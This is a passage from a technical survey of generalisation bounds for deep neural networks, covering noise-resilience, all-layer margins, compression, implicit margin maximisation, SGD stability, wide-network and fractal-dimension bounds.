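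The other option is to require that no ReLU input be close to zero, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) do in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*. Their proof, like the PAC-Bayes proof of 2017, starts from a guarantee for a network with random noise added to its weights. But it requires the noise to be harmless with high probability only at each input separately, rather than at all inputs at once, which allows much more noise.

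They then have to show that a network that resists noise on its training examples also resists it on new ones. They work through the layers in order. Suppose the hidden outputs and Jacobians of the lower layers are small at some input, and the ReLU inputs there are not too close to zero. Noise in the weights then changes the next layer only a little. A PAC-Bayes argument can therefore carry the condition on that layer from the training examples to most new examples, and the proof moves on to the next condition. Each step adds to the error, so the complexity term contains a factor of L:

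L × √h × (distance from initialisation) × K / √n,

up to constants and logarithms. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the change in all the weights, and K is the largest of five measured quantities. Four of them depend on Jacobian norms, hidden outputs and the margin. The fifth is inversely proportional to the smallest absolute ReLU input on the training set.

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter measured these quantities on MNIST networks with 40 neurons per layer. The first four were typically between 1 and 100 and grew with depth L as 1.57^L. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms reached between 1,000 and 100,000 and grew as 2.15^L. Measured sensitivity grew more slowly than the worst case but still exponentially, so a bound polynomial in Jacobian norms need not be polynomial in depth for an actual network.

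The fifth quantity dominated the bound. A network with seven hidden layers of 40 neurons has 14 million ReLU inputs on 50,000 examples. If they followed a standard normal distribution, the smallest absolute value would typically be about 10^−7. Leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest ReLU inputs reduced the quantity to around 10,000. Leaving out the smaller half of the ReLU inputs at each example reduced it to around 100, but the theorem does not permit either omission.

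With the fifth quantity included, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the two spectral bounds from 2017 for most of the networks. It was smaller at 28 layers, in a separate set of 12 runs with different training settings. All these figures leave out the dependence on n and some logarithms, so they can be used to compare the bounds but not as upper limits on the error.

Lipschitz augmentation has the same problem. Wei and Ma sketch a version for ReLU networks with an extra indicator for small ReLU inputs, and the bound again contains the inverse of the smallest input. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues adapted the technique to convolutional networks and needed a similar condition for max-pooling as well, that the largest value in each pooling window exceeds the second largest by a clear amount. The low-rank and sparse bounds of 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem because they use measured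 values only to replace the norms of the earlier layers.

The augmentation theorem does not apply to standard self-attention unless something restricts the inputs. Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but its Jacobian is finite at any particular input, so its sensitivity can be measured on the training data. However, the theorem also requires each layer's derivative to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the derivative of self-attention changes faster and faster as the inputs grow.

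### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replace this complicated proof with a much shorter one by changing the definition of the margin. The ordinary margin depends only on the final outputs. The all-layer margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the prediction when every layer can be disturbed at once.

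Write the network as a chain of layers f_1, …, f_L, and add a disturbance δ_i to the output of each, scaled by the length of that layer's input:

h_1 = f_1(x) + δ_1‖x‖, and h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i‖h_{i−1}‖ for the later layers.

The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest value of √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) for which the perturbations δ_1, …, δ_L make the network predict a class other than y. It is zero if the network already misclassifies x. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary margin.

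The scaling matters in deep networks. Consider a chain of L layers that each multiply a single number by 3, with the sign of the result as the prediction. For an input of 1, the output is 3^L. A disturbance can change the sign only by cancelling the multiplication in at least one layer, which takes a δ_i of size 3. The all-layer margin is therefore 3 at any depth and does not need to be normalised by a product of norms.

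The proof again replaces each layer f_i with a layer g_i from a finite list, chosen so that their outputs differ by at most ε_i times the length of the input. If we take the smallest disturbance that changes the original network's prediction and add the difference between f_i and g_i to it at each layer, the new network under this combined disturbance produces exactly the same hidden values as the disturbed original, so its prediction changes too. The all-layer margins of the two networks therefore differ by at most √(ε_1² + … + ε_L²).

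In the spectral proof, an error in the first layer could grow in every later layer. Here the disturbance at each layer cancels the error where it arises, so it never reaches the next layer. The lists for the separate layers combine without any amplification, and the complexity of the whole network is the sum of the layers' complexities C_i. For a network with no training errors, the resulting bound is, up to a constant and a small extra term,

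test error ≤ ((C_1 + … + C_L)/√n) × √(average of 1/m(x, y)² over the training set) × (ln n)².

This theorem contains no Lipschitz constant and covers ReLU networks without any condition on their inputs. Sensitivity enters the bound through m. If a small disturbance in the first layer grows exponentially on its way to the output at a training example, m is tiny there and the bound is large.

The difficulty is computing m. Searching for a disturbance that changes the prediction gives only an upper limit on m, because a smaller one might exist, whereas a valid bound needs a lower limit. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma prove such a limit: m is at least 1/√(κ_1² + … + κ_L²), where the main part of κ_i is

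(length of layer i's input) × (Jacobian norm from layer i to the output) / (ordinary margin).

The rest of κ_i depends on the Jacobian norms between other pairs of layers and on the smoothness of the activation.

All three quantities in this formula come from the same training example. The two bounds of 2019 and 2020 instead combine the worst value of each over the whole training set. Suppose one example has a layer input of length 10, a Jacobian norm of 1 and a margin of 10, and another has values of 1, 10 and 1. The ratio is 1 for the first example and 10 for the second, but combining the worst values gives 100. In its standard form, the new bound uses the root mean square of the two ratios, which is 7.1.

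Other forms of the theorem give bounds that shrink faster than 1/√n, at rates approaching 1/n, but they give more weight to the examples with the largest κ_i. Wei and Ma's earlier bound depends more favourably on the weight norms than the new bound does.

The argument also extends to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. For each training example, the theorem then uses the smallest all-layer margin over all permitted alterations.

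### Training networks to be less sensitive

If sensitivity on the training data affects generalisation, reducing it during training should lower the test error. Wei and Ma tested this in both papers.

In the first, they added a penalty on the squared derivative of the margin with respect to selected hidden layers, applied only where it exceeded 0.1. In the second, they took one gradient step to find disturbances of the hidden layers that increased the loss, then updated the weights to reduce the loss under those disturbances. The table gives their results for 16-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

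| Setting | Method | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | Jacobian penalty | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| No data augmentation | Jacobian penalty | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | Jacobian penalty | 6.20% | 5.57% |
| Standard training | All-layer margin | 4.15% | 3.42% |
| No data augmentation | All-layer margin | 9.59% | 6.74% |
| 20% of labels random | All-layer margin | 9.43% | 6.72% |

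The first three settings are deliberately unfavourable, and even with the penalty, the networks had a higher error than the 4.43% of a network trained in the standard way. The all-layer method also improved standard training. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the error from 20.12% to 19.14% with data augmentation, and from 31.94% to 26.09% without it. Dropout, which also disturbs hidden layers during training, did not give the same improvement. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the error on attacked images from 48.75% to 45.94%.

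Each result comes from a single run, and the all-layer figures are the lowest validation errors reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for both methods. The experiments support the idea that low sensitivity helps generalisation, but they do not test the size of the bounds, since a penalty can be useful even if the theorem that inspired it is vacuous.

### Noise stability and the compressed network

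Arora and colleagues instead used resistance to noise to compress networks. If later layers suppress random errors, one can store each weight matrix less precisely without changing the network's outputs much, and a network that takes few numbers to describe has a small generalisation gap.

Their main measure is the layer cushion μ_i, the largest number for which every training example satisfies

‖W_i z‖ ≥ μ_i × ‖W_i‖_F × ‖z‖,

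where z is the input to layer i. For the earlier matrix with one large singular value, the cushion is 0.88 if every input points along the stretched direction. For an identity matrix of the same width, it is only 0.03. An interlayer cushion ν_i applies the same idea to the Jacobians from layer i to the later layers. The compression algorithm replaces each matrix with its projections onto random matrices of plus and minus ones, fixed before seeing the data. The resulting errors behave like random noise, and larger cushions allow fewer projections.

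With c for the most by which a ReLU layer shortens its input, the complexity term for a fully connected network is, up to constants and logarithms,

(c × L × largest output length / γ) × √(Σ_i 1/(μ_i² ν_i²) / n).

The theorem also requires the network to respond almost linearly to the compression errors. It does not require smooth activations or a minimum ReLU input, but it bounds the test error of the compressed network only. The original and compressed networks have similar outputs on the training examples, but the proof does not show that they agree on new ones. Arora and colleagues left that step to future work. Nagarajan and Kolter later proved such a step for their own conditions, but their proof requires the minimum ReLU input.

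The 2018 bound was much smaller than its predecessors on VGG-19. Apart from depth, constants and logarithms, each bound is the square root of p/n, where p is an effective number of parameters. For the spectral bound, p was about 10^15, which gives about 140,000 at n = 50,000. In the new bound, the twelfth layer counted as about 23,000 parameters instead of its actual 2.4 million. But early layers compressed badly, and the sixth counted as 3.5 million, nearly six times its actual size. That layer alone gives a value of about 8, so the bound remains vacuous.

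AlexNet had larger cushions after training on true CIFAR-10 labels than after training on shuffled ones. For VGG-19, both the bound and the test error kept falling after the training error had almost reached zero, though by different amounts.

### Margins from optimal transport

A network can also generalise well because it maps examples of the same class to similar features. In *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) base a bound on this observation. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a classifier, which acts on those features.

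The transport distance between two equally large sets of points is the smallest average distance one has to move the points of the first set to turn it into the second. For class c, let n_c be the number of training examples and V_c the expected transport distance between the features of two independent samples of that size. If all examples of a class had identical features, V_c would be zero. For a fixed encoder, with probability at least 1 − δ,

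test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + average over classes of (Λ_c V_c / γ) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n),

where Λ_c is the Lipschitz constant of the margin with respect to the features.

The proof uses a classical duality theorem, by which the transport distance between two samples equals the largest difference that a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can have between its averages on them. V_c therefore replaces the Rademacher complexity. In general V_c shrinks only as n_c^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 512 features and 5,000 examples per class, that factor is 0.98. V_c shrinks much faster if the features lie close to a low-dimensional surface or form a few tight clusters.

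The bound still depends on a Lipschitz constant, Λ_c, which must hold for all inputs. Chuang and colleagues estimate Λ_c by the largest Jacobian norm on the training examples, which is only a lower limit. They also apply the formula to encoders trained on the same examples, although the theorem assumes a fixed encoder. A second version divides each margin by the size of its gradient and sets the Lipschitz constant of the result to 1. This value is nearly correct wherever the network is linear, but the gradient of a ReLU network usually jumps when a neuron switches on or off, so the normalised margin has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The computed values are therefore scores for comparing networks, not guaranteed bounds.

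In 2021, Chuang and colleagues tested their margins on eight sets of networks from a competition on predicting generalisation, which scored each measure by how much information it gave about the generalisation gap. Their margins beat the earlier margin-based measures on six of the eight sets. For VGG-type networks on CIFAR-10, the best version scored 40.9, against 5.3 for the spectrally normalised margin. For a set of networks trained on images of clothing, no version scored above 2.

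The transport-based margins, which divide the ordinary margins by the estimated Λ_c and V_c, also clearly separated a WideResNet trained on true labels (generalisation gap 12.9 points) from one trained on random labels (89.7 points). The two networks' ordinary margins were almost the same.

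## Using what the training algorithm prefers

The bounds so far depend on the trained weights and hold however those weights were found. But many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent reaches only some of them. Researchers call this preference implicit regularisation because it arises without a penalty term in the loss. A bound can use the preference if the solutions gradient descent favours have large margins or depend little on any single training example.

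### Linear classifiers approach the largest margin

A linear classifier predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of w · x. Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)), never reaches zero but keeps falling as w grows longer, so gradient descent lengthens w forever. Only the direction of w affects the predictions, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction it approaches. From any starting point and with a small enough step size,

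w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder,

where t is the number of steps, ŵ is the shortest vector with y_i ŵ · x_i ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder grows no faster than ln ln t. The direction of ŵ has the largest margin: no other direction gives a larger value for the smallest y_i w · x_i/‖w‖ in the training set.

Gradient descent turns w towards the direction with the largest margin because the loss has an exponential tail. Each step adds y_i x_i to w with a weight proportional to about exp(−y_i w · x_i). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2 per unit length of w, then at length 10 the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin matter, so the direction of w approaches that of a sum of their y_i x_i with non-negative coefficients. For a linear classifier, only the direction with the largest margin has this property.

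Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the margin's distance from its maximum shrinks as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Halving that distance after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, during which the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why a classifier can keep improving on new data long after its training error has reached zero. They also note that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, tends toward a different solution.

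### Deep networks approach a weaker kind of optimum

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order H if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases is homogeneous of order L. Its normalised margin is the smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of all weights.

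The theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the exact normalised margin tends to zero. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising the length of θ while keeping every margin at least 1. These are first-order conditions, like a zero derivative for a function of one variable. They guarantee the largest margin for linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

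Training can fail to reach the largest normalised margin a network allows. For example, take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 100 degrees, both labelled +1, and a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. Suppose that at the start of training each neuron's incoming weights point along a different input and its outgoing weight is positive. Each neuron is then active only on its own input, so training lengthens the weights without turning them, and the normalised margin never exceeds 0.25. A network that uses a single neuron pointing halfway between the inputs can reach 0.32.

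*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that in one setting a KKT point of the margin problem is at least a local optimum, by comparing the problem with a convex one. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's theorem also covers only gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Their version for nonzero step sizes requires a smooth activation, such as the square function.

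### From a growing margin to a bound

The peeling bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir fits this theory well, because it contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin. Let q be the smallest training margin divided by that product. For a network with one output, no training errors and inputs of length at most 1, the complexity term is, apart from the cost of the grid over norms,

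2 × (1 + √(2L ln 2)) / (q√n).

Lyu and Li show that a smoothed version of q also never decreases once the loss is low enough, so longer training should make the bound smaller. With five layers and 50,000 examples, the term is 0.0325/q, so it falls below 1 only if q exceeds 0.0325. The largest possible q is 1, but if each of the four hidden layers has ten equal singular values, q is at most 0.01 and the term is at least 3.2.

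The theory does not guarantee any particular value of q. It applies equally to a network that fits random labels, whose margin also grows but may level off at a much lower value. It also guarantees little about training for a finite time. The smoothed margin at any moment is a lower bound on all its later values, but it is close to zero when the loss has only just fallen below the threshold.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but this drove the training loss below 10^−800.

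Someone with a trained network can measure q directly and put it into the bound, so the theory helps explain why q might be large but does not make the bound smaller.

### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, and it does not use the margin. A short argument shows that stability limits the generalisation gap, and *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a version for randomised algorithms.

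Let S be a training set z_1, …, z_n, and let S_i be the same set with a new example z_i′ in place of z_i. Write ℓ(S; z) for the loss on example z after training on S. Since z_i and z_i′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them leaves every expected value unchanged. The expected loss on a training example, E ℓ(S; z_i), therefore equals E ℓ(S_i; z_i′). The expected loss on a new example is E ℓ(S; z_i′), so

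expected gap = average over i of E[ℓ(S; z_i′) − ℓ(S_i; z_i′)].

Both terms are losses on the same example, for networks whose training sets differ in one example. If replacing one training example never changes the expected loss on any example by more than ε, the algorithm is uniformly stable and the expected generalisation gap is at most ε. This bounds the average gap over training sets and the random choices made during training, so a particular trained network can have a larger gap.

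### Where SGD needs a weight Lipschitz constant

Hardt and colleagues bound ε for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by comparing two runs on training sets that differ only in example i. Both runs start from the same weights and use examples in the same random order. Let G be the weight Lipschitz constant of the loss, α_t the step size at step t, and β the smoothness constant, which is the most the gradient can change per unit change in the weights.

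At most steps, both runs use the same example. Their distance in weight space then grows by a factor of at most 1 + α_tβ, or not at all if the loss is convex and the steps are small. With probability 1/n, a step uses example i, and the two different gradients can add up to 2α_tG to the distance. At the end of training, the losses differ by at most G times the distance between the weights. G therefore enters the proof twice, and for convex losses the result is

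ε ≤ (2G²/n) × (sum of all step sizes).

Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, limits how much a step adds to the distance between the runs' weights when the runs use different examples. It does not limit G, which the proof uses in its last step to convert that distance into a difference between losses.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the factors 1 + α_tβ multiply. With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, their product after one pass over 50,000 examples could be as large as about e^5,000. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by requiring α_t ≤ c/t. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until they first reach example i, by which time the steps are usually small. For losses between 0 and 1, T steps then give

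ε ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) × (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)).

With n = 50,000, ten passes over the data and β = c = G = 1, the bound is 0.04. However, the 500,000 step sizes add up to only 13.7, the same total as 137 steps of size 0.1. Raising β to 100 increases the bound to 8.9.

β can be large in practice. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (Wang and Ma, 2022) cites experiments in which gradient descent drives the curvature of the loss up to about 2 divided by the step size. At that curvature, the proof allows the distance between the two runs to triple at every step. G can also be infinite unless something limits the weights. If the constants and the number of steps are the same, the bound has the same value for true and random labels, which is the objection Zhang and colleagues raised.

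### Replacing the constant with the training loss

Uniform stability is a worst case over training sets and test examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) introduces on-average stability, which averages over the data and the position of the replaced example. Its squared form, D², is the average over i of the expected squared distance between the weights learned from the training set S and those learned from S_i, which is S with its i-th example replaced. D² can be used to bound the generalisation gap without the Lipschitz constant G.

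The argument uses a property of smooth losses that are never negative. At any point, a step of length ‖gradient‖/β downhill lowers the loss by at least ‖gradient‖²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below zero, so

‖gradient‖² ≤ 2β × loss.

Gradients are therefore small on examples that the network already fits. Applying this at the training examples, and adding a term for the curvature, gives

expected gap ≤ D × √(2β × expected training loss) + βD²/2.

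The square root replaces G. It is 0.2 when β = 1 and the training loss is 0.02, and it goes to zero with the training loss. Unlike G, the training loss also depends on the labels and on how well training succeeded.

On-average stability removes the worst-case Lipschitz constant, but the smoothness constant β must still hold for all allowed weights. In a deep network, both the slope and the curvature can grow without limit as the weights grow.

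### SGD on homogeneous networks

One way to keep β finite is to look only at the direction of the weights. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, do this for networks that are homogeneous of order H > 2. They use the loss max(0, −y f(x)), which is zero for correctly classified examples and also homogeneous of order H. Its gradient grows as ‖w‖^(H−1). A step of size η therefore changes the direction of the weights as much as a step of size

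η × ‖w‖^(H−2)

would on the sphere of weight vectors with length 1. With H = 3 and ‖w‖ = 0.01, a step of 0.1 has an effective size of only 0.001.

The effective steps have to shrink as 1/t, as in the classical proof, but the actual steps can be larger because this loss makes the weights shrink during training. If ‖w‖ falls as 1/√t, an effective step of order 1/t corresponds to an actual step of order t^((H−4)/2). The actual step is then of order 1/√t for H = 3 and constant for H = 4. For a ten-layer network (H = 10), it would have to grow as t³.

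Ma and colleagues keep H small by dividing the weights of the earlier layers by their norms, so that only the last H layers count. They show that suitable step sizes exist, but they don't show that every schedule of the right order works. In their experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t trained the network faster and to a higher accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

Their first theorem needs a weight Lipschitz constant on the sphere, but requires the loss to be only approximately smooth, to allow for ReLU. The second drops the Lipschitz constant and uses on-average stability. It requires exact smoothness, which rules out ReLU but permits, for example, the squared ReLU with a squared version of the loss. Let a be the largest loss on any example and b the smallest achievable expected loss, both on the sphere. After T steps the expected gap is, up to a constant,

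n^(−(m+2)/(m+3)) × (1 + T/n)^(1/(m+3)) × T^(m/(m+3)), where m = (4c/b) × (2a + β/H)

and c ≥ 1 depends on the step sizes. The gap tends to zero as n grows if T grows more slowly than n^(1+2/(m+1)), which allows more than one pass over the data.

After one pass, the bound shrinks very slowly, as n^(−2/(m+3)). Since a is at least b, m is more than 8, so the rate is never faster than n^(−2/11). In Ma and colleagues' example of a two-weight loss, m is about 45 if c = 1, so halving the bound would take about 18 million times as many examples.

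The theorem also requires b to be positive, which generally means noisy labels, and the training loss must stay above b/2 throughout. This excludes networks that fit noisy training data perfectly. The restriction is partly unavoidable, because a training loss of b/2 or less implies a gap of at least b/2. But cleaner labels reduce b and increase m, so the bound gets worse as the task gets easier. The gap is also measured in loss rather than error rate. A misclassified example with an output close to zero adds almost nothing to this loss, so a small loss does not guarantee a low error rate.

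### Very wide networks

A network with very wide layers can fit its training data while its weights stay close to their initial values. Near those values, its output is nearly a linear function of the weights, so training resembles fitting a linear model. This model's features are the derivatives of the initial network's output with respect to each weight, and the corresponding similarity measure between inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

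In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues assume that some linear combination of these features separates the training data. Let τ be the margin of the best such combination when its coefficients form a vector of length 1. For the logistic loss, the expected loss on new examples, averaged over all steps of gradient descent, is at most

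Õ(L^6/(nτ²)).

The proof first shows that the weights stay within a distance of about 1/τ of their initial values during training. For inputs of length 1, the networks in that region have Rademacher complexity 1/(τ√n), up to logarithmic factors. When the training loss is close to zero, a refined inequality uses the square of this complexity instead, which is 1/(nτ²).

The powers of L come partly from a local weight Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in the weights within a given region. Earlier proofs tracked a weight change layer by layer and got a constant that grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues instead bound the change in the output on a fine grid of inputs, then extend the bound to the inputs between grid points. The number of grid points is exponential in L, but the required width depends only on the logarithm of that number.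 The resulting constant is at most about L², up to logarithmic factors.

With τ = 1 and 50,000 examples, L^6/(nτ²) is 0.31 for five layers and 20 for ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. The condition on width is much stricter. The width must exceed n³L^16 d/τ^8 up to logarithms, where d is the input dimension, and n³ alone is about 10^14. In an experiment on artificial data, the test error was about 0.15d²/n, which matches the predicted rate. But the network had only two layers, and its width of 128 was far below what the theorem requires.

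*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with smooth activations to the predictor that gradient descent produces using the kernel of an infinitely wide network. With step size η, the mean squared difference between their predictions after T steps is at most about C^L d(ηT)^4/width, where the constant C depends on the activation. The known guarantees for kernel methods therefore also apply to a wide enough network.

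Those guarantees bound the excess risk in regression with squared loss, which is the expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. The rate is n^(−2s/(2s+κ)), where s measures how smooth the target function is and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's function class is. No method can achieve a faster rate under the same conditions, up to logarithmic factors. In the borderline case of s = 1/2 and κ = 1, the rate is 1/√n, and a larger s makes it faster. In that case, 50,000 examples would require a width of about 6 × 10^11 and about 224 training steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

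Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only networks that stay close to the linear approximation. It does not explain what a network gains by learning new features, and its bound still depends exponentially on depth through the factor C^L.

### Bounding the norms by the training loss

Wang and Ma's bound combines the peeling bound with an upper limit on how much the Frobenius norms can grow during training. It does not require large width, smoothness or a Lipschitz constant.

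In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of one layer doubles the output. The output therefore equals the sum of that layer's weights multiplied by the output's derivatives with respect to them. Using this fact, Wang and Ma show that under gradient flow with squared loss and labels between −1 and 1, the squared norm of every layer grows at a rate of at most

2√(2ℓ) × (1 − √(2ℓ)),

where ℓ is the current training loss. The total over the whole of training is the cumulative loss CL. Every layer therefore ends with a squared norm of at most its initial value plus CL. Putting this into the peeling bound gives, up to constants and a factor that depends on depth,

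(initial squared norm + CL)^(L/2) / √n.

Training that reduces the loss quickly makes CL small. For gradient descent with discrete steps, the proof also requires bounded outputs and small step sizes that decay almost as fast as 1/t. For SGD, the proof bounds only the expected norms. Making the guarantee hold with probability close to 95% multiplies each squared norm in the bound by 20, and therefore the main term by 400 for a four-layer network.

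In 2022 Wang and Ma reported non-vacuous bounds for small networks on a regression task and on telling the digits 0 and 1 apart. On larger networks they measured only CL. For a VGG-16 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, CL rose with label noise, as it should, from 6.60 with the true labels to 21.20 with 20% noise and 50.57 with 80%. But for this 16-layer network, the main term of the bound includes 6.60^8, which is about 3.6 million. With 10,000 training examples, that term is about 36,000 even without the initial norms. These experiments also used a constant step size of 0.1, which the theorem does not cover.

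The formula still contains a product over the layers and uses the training loss to bound each norm from above. Anyone who has the trained weights can instead measure the norms and apply the peeling bound directly, which gives a result at least as good, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

### Which assumptions does ordinary training meet?

The table lists the main conditions for each result. For Ma and colleagues, it describes the theorem without a Lipschitz constant.

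| Result | Width | Step size | Activation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li | Any | Infinitesimal for ReLU | Homogeneous | Network fits every training example |
| Hardt and colleagues | Any | At most c/t | Smooth | No separation needed |
| Ma and colleagues | Any | Of order t^((H−4)/2), set by the weight norm | Smooth and homogeneous in the last H layers | Best achievable loss is above zero |
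| Li and colleagues | At least n³L^16 d/τ^8 | Constant, at most 4/(5L) | ReLU | NTK features separate the classes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Polynomial in n, exponential in L | Constant for full-batch training, smaller with more data for SGD | Smooth and bounded, such as tanh | Smooth target function, no separation needed |
| Wang and Ma | Any | Small, decaying almost as 1/t | ReLU | Bounded outputs, no separation needed |

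Lyu and Li's conditions are the closest to ordinary training. Their theorem covers cross-entropy loss, and many image classifiers trained with that loss fit all their training examples. A ReLU network without biases is also homogeneous, as the theorem requires. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin grow in a network with biases, though they could not prove that it must.

No practical network meets the width conditions at ordinary sample sizes. Training can meet the step-size conditions but rarely does, because most training keeps the step size large for many epochs, whereas steps of c/t become tiny within the first pass over the data. Li and colleagues' result allows a constant step size, but it requires using the whole training set at every step and takes roughly n/η steps. For five layers and 50,000 examples, that is more than 300,000 passes over the data.

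The loss also matters. The argument of Ma and colleagues relies on the weights shrinking, but Lyu and Li proved that with cross-entropy, the weights of a homogeneous network eventually grow without limit once it fits the training data. None of the six results covers networks trained with Adam.

Some guarantees don't cover the final network, even when their assumptions hold. The bounds of Hardt and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues limit the average gap over many training sets. The bound of Li and colleagues limits the average loss over all the networks visited during training. For full-batch gradient descent, the bounds of Zhou and colleagues and of Wang and Ma cover the final network with high probability.

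## Using the geometry of the weights visited in training

When SGD runs with a constant step size, the weights keep moving through a small region after the training loss has levelled off, because each step uses a different batch of examples. Standard counting arguments bound the generalisation gap by about √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. This bound is vacuous for most networks. But the weights visited late in training may fill only a thin, irregular part of the d-dimensional space. *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces d with the dimension of the visited set, which need not be a whole number.

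### Box-counting dimension

Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover a set. The box-counting dimension is the limit of ln N(ε) / ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks to zero. Halving the radius doubles the number of balls for a line segment and quadruples it for a square, so their dimensions are 1 and 2. The dimension does not depend on the surrounding space, so a line segment in a space of a million dimensions still has dimension 1.

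The Cantor set has a fractional dimension. It is what is left of the interval from 0 to 1 when we remove the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After k rounds, 2^k pieces of length 3^(−k) remain, so the dimension is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

Şimşekli and colleagues used the closely related Hausdorff dimension and modelled SGD as a continuous-time random process with occasional large jumps. In this model, more frequent large jumps break the path of the weights into clusters and lower its dimension. In 2020 they trained VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the generalisation gap rose with the estimated dimension. The 4-layer network had the fewest weights but a much higher dimension and a larger gap than the others.

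### Where the weight Lipschitz constant enters

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and N balls of radius ε cover the visited weights. With high probability, the training loss on n examples differs from the expected loss by at most about √(ln N/(2n)) at all N centres. Since N is roughly ε^(−dim), ln N is about dim × ln(1/ε), so the bound depends on the dimension of the set of visited weights instead of the number of parameters.

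The other visited weights lie within ε of a centre. If the weight Lipschitz constant is G, replacing a weight vector with its nearest centre changes the training loss and the expected loss by at most Gε each. Setting ε = 1/(G√n) limits each change to 1/√n and makes ln(1/ε) equal to ½ ln(nG²).

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the bound in this form:

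largest gap ≤ 2√(((dim + 1) × ln²(nG²) + ln(7M/δ)) / n).

For a set of dimension 1, with n = 50,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.14 if G = 1 and 1.36 if G = 10^21, the order of magnitude found earlier for ten layers of 100 neurons. If G is infinite, there is no bound.

The argument about the centres assumes that they do not depend on the training data, but the weights visited in training do depend on it. The constant M limits how strong this dependence can be, and Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify. The theorem holds only when n exceeds an unknown threshold.

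### Measuring distance by the losses

Dupuis and colleagues removed G in 2023 by changing the distance. Write ℓ(w; z_i) for the loss of weights w on training example z_i. Their distance is

distance(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ_i |ℓ(w; z_i) − ℓ(w′; z_i)|.

If two settings of the weights have losses of (0.1, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) on three training examples, the distance between them is 0.2. Two rescaled copies of the same ReLU network are at distance zero, even if their weights are far apart.

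If a setting of the weights lies within ε of a centre in this distance, its training loss differs from the centre's by at most ε, with no Lipschitz constant involved. Their expected losses could still differ by more, because networks that agree on the training examples may disagree on new ones. A standard Rademacher argument solves this problem for a set of weights fixed in advance, but not for a set that depends on the data. Dupuis and colleagues therefore divide the visited weights into about √n bands according to their expected loss and cover each band separately. Nobody can observe these bands, but the proof requires only that they exist. Within each band, expected losses differ by at most about 1/√n.

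For a loss between 0 and 1 and every sufficiently small ε, the result is

largest gap ≤ 1/(√n − 1) + ε + √((2/n) × (dim × ln(2/ε) + ln(√n/δ) + I)),

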